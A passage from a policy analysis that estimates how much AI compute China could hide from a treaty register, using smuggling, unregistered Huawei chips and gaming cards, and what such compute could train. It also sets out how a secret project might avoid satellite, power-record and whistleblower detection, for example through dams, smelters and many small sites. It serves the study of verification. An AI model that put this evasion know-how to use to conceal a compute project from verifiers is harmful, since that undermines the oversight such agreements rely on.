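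The cluster limit therefore determines how many households verification would cover. At 16 H100e, it leaves out nearly all of them. At 1 H100e, it would cover anyone with three RTX 5090s, or with a single future gaming card 2.4 times as fast as the 5090.

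## Adding up the hidden compute and testing what it could do

A state hiding compute could use all of these gaps at once, so an analyst needs to add them up. China is the best test case because nearly all the public evidence concerns it. Suppose a US-China agreement takes effect on January 1, 2027. China submits a register of its chips, and verifiers compare it with the records of TSMC, Nvidia and the memory makers.

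Based on the shipment figures and forecasts in earlier sections, Huawei will have sold Ascend chips totaling about 1.6 million H100e between 2024 and the end of 2026. Most of these are in data centers that China would have little reason to leave off its register, because companies bought the chips openly and foreign analysts track the sales. The estimate below covers only chips that China could leave off the register without the comparison proving that China has them.

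### Counting each chip once

The same silicon appears in several published figures. A die that TSMC made for Huawei in 2024 is part of the estimated stockpile, then part of Huawei's 2025 shipments after packaging. It is also in the ownership data, where Epoch AI assigns all Ascends to Chinese customers as a group.

The true total is probably not far above the 1.12 million H100e that the ownership data assign to China. An analyst who added the larger stockpile estimate (870,000) and Huawei's shipments for 2024 and 2025 (about 755,000) to that figure would get more than 2.7 million. Huawei's shipments and the roughly 370,000 H100e that Nvidia sold legally in China come to 1.125 million, almost exactly the ownership figure. The match is partly luck, given the errors in both numbers, but it is another sign that the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips, so an analyst can add them.

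Adding together different estimates of the same stockpile would also count dies more than once. IFP's *The H20 Problem* estimates that TSMC made more than 3 million dies for Chinese AI work, compared with 2 million and 2.9 million in the estimates covered earlier. The three estimates cover largely the same dies, although IFP also includes some that broke no US rule.

A secret 7 nm line and unreported production at SMIC would compete for the same scarce memory, so they belong in one row of the table. Smuggled chips are probably also among the million or so that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for worldwide, so that million is useful for comparison but should not be added to the total. A simple test for double counting is whether an inspector's discovery of a particular chip would shrink exactly one row.

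### The combined estimate

All figures are in H100e and describe China at the end of 2026.

| Gap | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators smuggled through 2025 | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million |
| Chinese-made accelerators left off the register | 10,000 | 90,000 | 330,000 |
| Stored dies and memory, if packaged | 0 | 50,000 | 220,000 |
| Legally bought chips falsely reported as dead | 0 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
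| Gaming cards gathered in server halls | 0 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | 300,000 | 830,000 | 2.3 million |
| Share of a world stock of 55 million | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.2% |

The smuggling row is Epoch AI's estimate, and it makes up four-fifths of the central total. Trade statistics offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At about $40,000 for an H100 with its share of the server and network, the $3.2 billion difference would buy 80,000 H100e. This gap covers only one route over two years, so it supports a total in the hundreds of thousands but can't narrow the range much.

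For Chinese-made chips, the high value assumes that Huawei makes the 540,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects in 2026, but China declares only 210,000, the bottom of the Institute for Progress's range for Ascend 950 output that year. Outside estimates could not disprove the lower figure. The central value, a tenth of Huawei's forecast output for 2026, is a judgment.

The high value for stored parts assumes that Huawei packaged none of the Samsung memory it had left at the start of 2026. The low value assumes it packaged all of it, which is more likely. The central value is roughly the error that comes from not knowing Huawei's packaging yield. For chips reported as dead, the true loss is 3 percent a year, and the verifier expects 4 percent in the central case and 9 percent in the high one. The gaming row represents about 50,000 or 240,000 RTX 5090s. It is the weakest row because there is no good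 count of the cards Chinese companies have collected.

The table leaves out smuggling in 2026. Another year like 2025 would add 480,000 H100e and raise the central total to about 1.3 million, though tighter US rules may have reduced smuggling since November.

Adding up all the low values and, separately, all the high values gives an extreme range. If the errors in the five rows were independent, a range of about 450,000 to 1.8 million would be more reasonable. But the rows depend partly on the same decision, because a government set on cheating would use every gap, while one that meant to comply would try to close them all.

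The total also overstates the compute one secret project would have. Private companies hold most of the smuggled chips and use them for ordinary business. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100e, including chips rented abroad, but is confident of that figure only to within a factor of ten. Taking 660,000 H100e from these companies would remove nearly a quarter of their compute during a shortage, and many people would know about it, including some who were angry.

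### The size of the world stock

The share in the table's last row depends on a projected world total. The world had 20 to 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of chip sales, shows Nvidia shipping 2.96 million H100e in the last quarter of that year, or 65.5 percent of the total. All the companies therefore shipped about 4.5 million. Epoch AI finds that the compute sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, sales in 2026 come to about 33 million H100e, and the stock reaches roughly 55 million by the end of the year.

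Nvidia's expected 23 million for 2026 gives a similar answer. If Nvidia kept its 65.5 percent share, the whole industry would sell 35 million.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 but were running only about 16 million. The other 4 million, almost five times the central estimate of hidden compute, were presumably in warehouses, in transit or in unfinished buildings. On the first day of an agreement, inspectors would find many chips that were uninstalled for innocent reasons, which would give a cheating state some cover.

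### How the total compares with published assumptions

In July 2026, the nonprofit AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every kind of thinking) until 2040. They keep building data centers under monitoring and make most research public, but slow the search for better algorithms. One branch follows a secret Chinese project with about 500,000 H100e, at a time when the world has about 200 million. The project has 0.25 percent of the world's compute, which equals 0.5 percent of what declared projects use for AI research, since that research takes up half the total.

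A supplement to the scenario, quoted in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median was 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance that somebody later discovers the project. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by another member of the team, gives the median share as roughly 0.5 percent, so the two medians imply a world stock of about 300 million H100e.

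The central total in the table, 830,000 H100e, is 1.5 percent of today's stock, just above the top of that interval. Most of the difference comes from comparing different dates, since the same total would be only 0.4 percent of the scenario's 200 million. In absolute terms, the scenario's 500,000 is a moderate assumption, well inside the range for what China could already have outside a register.

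Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of one million is also close to the central total, but it covers the whole world. It would leave out Chinese-made chips that never appeared in any sales estimate, and it includes smuggled chips and small owners' chips in countries with no secret project.

### What the hidden chips could train

The compute available for a training run is

total FLOP = H100e × 989 × 10¹² × utilization × seconds

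Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. At 30 percent utilization, 500,000 H100e would perform 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about 5 × 10²⁷, in a year of 31.5 million seconds. This uses the H100's 16-bit speed, and training in 8-bit arithmetic would double the result. The table's low total of 300,000 H100e would give 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, and its central total would give 7.8 × 10²⁷.

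Developers seldom disclose how much compute they used to train their newest models, so comparisons with the 2026 frontier depend on projections. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimated that a US national project could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times as much as the largest model in mid-2025, which therefore used about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the frontier has kept growing fivefold a year, as it had until then, the largest runs would have reached 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026 and would reach about 4.5 × 10²⁷ by the end of the year. So 500,000 H100e running for a whole year could roughly match the largest run of 2026.

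The secret project could train a smaller frontier model, using 10²⁶ FLOP, about every eight days. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected ten models above that threshold by 2026.

A secret project that could match the largest training run would not necessarily match a leading company. Companies use much of their compute for experiments and for serving customers, and a secret project would need to run experiments too. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. It expected leading developers' compute to grow faster than the world stock in 2026. A secret project with 500,000 H100e would have had at least an eighth of the three companies' combined compute then, but would have a considerably smaller share now. It would also have to catch up on data and engineering know-how, which FLOP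 counts don't measure.

### Why the answer depends on the rule

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a hard limit on the compute in one training run. The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest. The table shows how long different amounts of hidden compute would take to reach each limit, at 30 percent utilization and 16-bit speed.

| Limit on one run | 5,000 H100e | 300,000 H100e | 830,000 H100e |
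|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (Scher and colleagues) | 8 days | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (one proposal) | 78 days | 31 hours | 11 hours |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (two proposals) | 21 years | 130 days | 47 days |

Under the lowest limit, the size of the hidden stock hardly matters, because 107 H100e could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, and no count of fabs, chips or data centers will ever be accurate enough to rule out a stock that small. Under the highest limit, a violator would need about 107,000 H100e to finish within a year. Verifiers have a real chance of finding a project that size, and shrinking the largest gaps could leave a violator with too little compute for it.

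Passing the limit does not by itself make a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and they consider a limit that is too high much worse than one that is too low. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two near-frontier models of 2025 that anybody can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a violator who stopped just past the limit would have a weaker model than these. The worry is a violator who keeps going, because 830,000 H100e could exceed the limit nearly 8,000-fold in a year.

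Plan A applies a different standard because it lets declared projects keep growing. A secret project is then dangerous mainly if it overtakes them, and 500,000 H100e is small next to 100 million. But the same growth makes verification harder, as *Five counterintuitive insights* points out in a footnote, because a fixed amount of hidden compute becomes a smaller share of the total. To rule out a hidden 500,000 H100e, verifiers have to account for 99.1 percent of today's 55 million, but 99.75 percent of 200 million.

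A freeze with deep cuts is the worst case for a verifier. Some critics of Plan A would prefer to destroy most existing accelerators, along with the fabs and the machines that equip them. If the parties cut their declared compute to 1 million H100e, a hidden 830,000 H100e would almost equal it. One of Plan A's lead authors argues that a secret project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little advantage under Plan A but might gain a lot in a world that had dismantled its chip industry, where it could spend ten years improving its algorithms while everyone else made no progress.

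### How better algorithms move the line

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a constant factor each year, then

H100e needed after t years = H100e needed today ÷ (yearly factor)^t

By a common estimate, the compute needed to train a language model to a given capability fell by a factor of about three a year up to 2023. The rate in 2026 is much less certain because companies keep many of their best methods private, so the table also shows a slower and a faster case. The table starts with a capability that 500,000 H100e would take a year to train today. The last column gives the time until 10,000 H100e would be enough, which is about the smallest site that satellites find reliably.

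| Compute needed falls each year by | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Below 10,000 H100e after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 250,000 | 62,500 | 15,600 | 5.6 years |
| 3 times | 167,000 | 18,500 | 2,100 | 3.6 years |
| 10 times | 50,000 | 500 | 5 | 1.7 years |

In the threefold case, a secret project that needs a huge site in 2027 could fit into an unremarkable building by the middle of 2030. A verifier who had shown in 2027 that no state was hiding 100,000 H100e could rely on that finding for only a few years.

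The same arithmetic applies to the treaty draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. At a threefold rate, developers could match gpt-oss-120B within that limit about a year and a half after its release, in early 2027. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their limit to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time an agreement starts, and their draft also restricts research on algorithms. This restriction would slow the public work that a secret project could copy, but it would do less to slow the project's own researchers, who would be breaking the agreement anyway.

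The calculation probably exaggerates what a small project could gain. Some advances, such as a new model architecture or a better training method, spread easily between groups. Others depend on large collections of training tasks, software written for particular chips, or enough compute to test an idea at full scale. So a team with 10,000 H100e might be unable to reproduce the best models even if it knew how they worked.

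### Whether other checks would find the project

Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1 megawatt for every 1,000 H100e, so 500,000 H100e would need at least 500 megawatts. Epoch AI finds that data centers draw roughly twice the rated power of their chips, so 500,000 actual H100s would need about 700 megawatts. A single site would need a very large cooling plant to remove the heat from that much power. Satellite images would show the plant, but analysts would still have to work out what it was for.

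A state has some ways to disguise such a site. The covert Chinese project in Plan A is under a hydroelectric dam, which provides power and cooling water without an obvious connection to the grid. A state could also use a steelworks or smelter that already draws enough power. Even in the United States, where nobody is trying to hide large power users, a large, steady load isn't enough to identify what a site is for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts, the largest of which use up to 500 megawatts.

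Splitting the project makes each site harder to spot but wastes compute. The last column below shows a year of training with the previous section's penalty for separate sites applied.

| H100e per site | Sites | Power per site | Cooling visible from outside | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1 | 500 MW | Industrial cooling plant | 4.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 10,000 | 50 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 2.2 × 10²⁷ |
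| 1,000 | 500 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 100 | 5,000 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 9 × 10²⁶ |

The project would keep about a fifth of its training compute even across 5,000 container-sized sites, if the penalty keeps growing as slowly as it does between one site and eight. No one has tested this at anything near that scale.

Koopmanschap and Barten explain why satellite detection fails at about 10 megawatts. A site with 10,000 H100e fits into roughly 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. At 1 megawatt, a site has no cooling towers and uses the same chillers as hotels and supermarkets. At 0.1 megawatts, it fits into a 12-meter container.

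The evidence for the limit is thin and comes mainly from one image classifier, built by Joshua Clymer, which found every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one open-source analysis cannot show how small a site an intelligence agency could find. They say a state trying to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e might succeed, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

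Electricity records are also less useful for finding small data centers. Between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check them all. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other commercial customers in the United States alone use about that much power. Utilities would also have to hand over the records, which a cheating government could prevent. Power measurements inside a declared data center can help inspectors work out what its chips are doing, but inspectors can't take them at a site they haven't found.

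Whistleblowers are the check that improves as a project spreads out, because more sites need more people. If each insider has the same small chance of exposing the project in a given year, then

chance of staying secret = (1 − chance per person)^(people × years)

If each insider had a one in a thousand chance of exposing the project each year, a project with 1,000 insiders would have a 37 percent chance of staying secret for one year and a 5 percent chance of lasting three. With 100 insiders, the chances would be 90 percent and 74 percent. The one in a thousand figure is invented, and the real chance might be far lower under a government that can threaten people's families. But the formula shows why a project with 500,000 H100e is much harder to keep secret than one with 5,000, which a few dozen trusted people could run.

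### Would a secret project be caught or fall behind?

The AI Futures Project thinks that a secret project of the size in its scenario would probably fail, mainly because progress depends heavily on compute and the project would have very little. The group also thinks somebody would very likely detect it, though they are less sure of that. They expect that by 2040 there will be reliable lie detectors and better ways to inspect AI work without revealing its contents. Neither exists yet in a form that a verifier could rely on.

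One reader objected that the scenario's secret project takes more than ten years to do what racing companies would have done in about one, even though nearly all new algorithms are public. The authors replied that Plan A deliberately gets most of its progress from more compute, which inspectors can guard, and holds back progress in algorithms, which leak.

*Five counterintuitive insights* estimates how much would leak. If half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute, then

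share leaked = 0.5 × share of algorithms and data leaked + 0.5 × share of model weights leaked

If all research were public, 67 percent of the progress in algorithms and data would reach secret projects and thieves would get 10 percent of the model weights, so secret projects would get 38 percent of progress in total. (The post's table labels the 67 percent "defended", but its totals only work if that share is leaked.) Strict secrecy would cut the total to 7 percent. These are one person's guesses, but they imply that, with all research public, a project with half a percent of its rivals' compute would get more than a third of their progress.

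The same writer estimates an overall risk of about 20 percent that, under Plan A, a secret project overtakes the deal or is on course to. He thinks the deal is more likely to collapse, with a probability of about 50 percent in ten years. A 20 percent risk is still hard to reconcile with the view that secret projects are a minor problem.

Other critics doubt that compute will remain the constraint. One commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* pointed out that 1.5 million H100e perform at least 1.5 billion trillion operations per second, and that a human brain may need only a thousand trillion. By that estimate, the hidden chips could run more than a million brains' worth of computation. Estimates for the brain vary enormously, and nobody knows how to write software that uses chips as efficiently as a brain, so the comparison is a poor guide to the next few years. But it suggests that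 physical limits would not prevent a hidden project of this size from becoming dangerous after a breakthrough in algorithms.

People who expect detection also argue that a government frightened enough of AI to sign a strict agreement may not want to build the thing it fears, especially if it expects the other side to bomb a secret site. One supporter of dismantling the chip industry thinks there is over a 70 percent chance that spies would uncover a secret project. The counterargument is that both governments could fear AI and still cheat, because each would gain power from a system slightly better than the agreement allows.

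Few people on either side expect a single site with 500,000 H100e to stay hidden for ten years, and few expect anyone to find every site with 1,000. The two sides mostly disagree about whether a project made up of the smaller sites could be decisive. It probably could not if declared projects were 200 times larger and still growing, unless it found a much better algorithm. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, however, it could far exceed the cap within weeks, and the main protection left would be that people who knew about it might report it.
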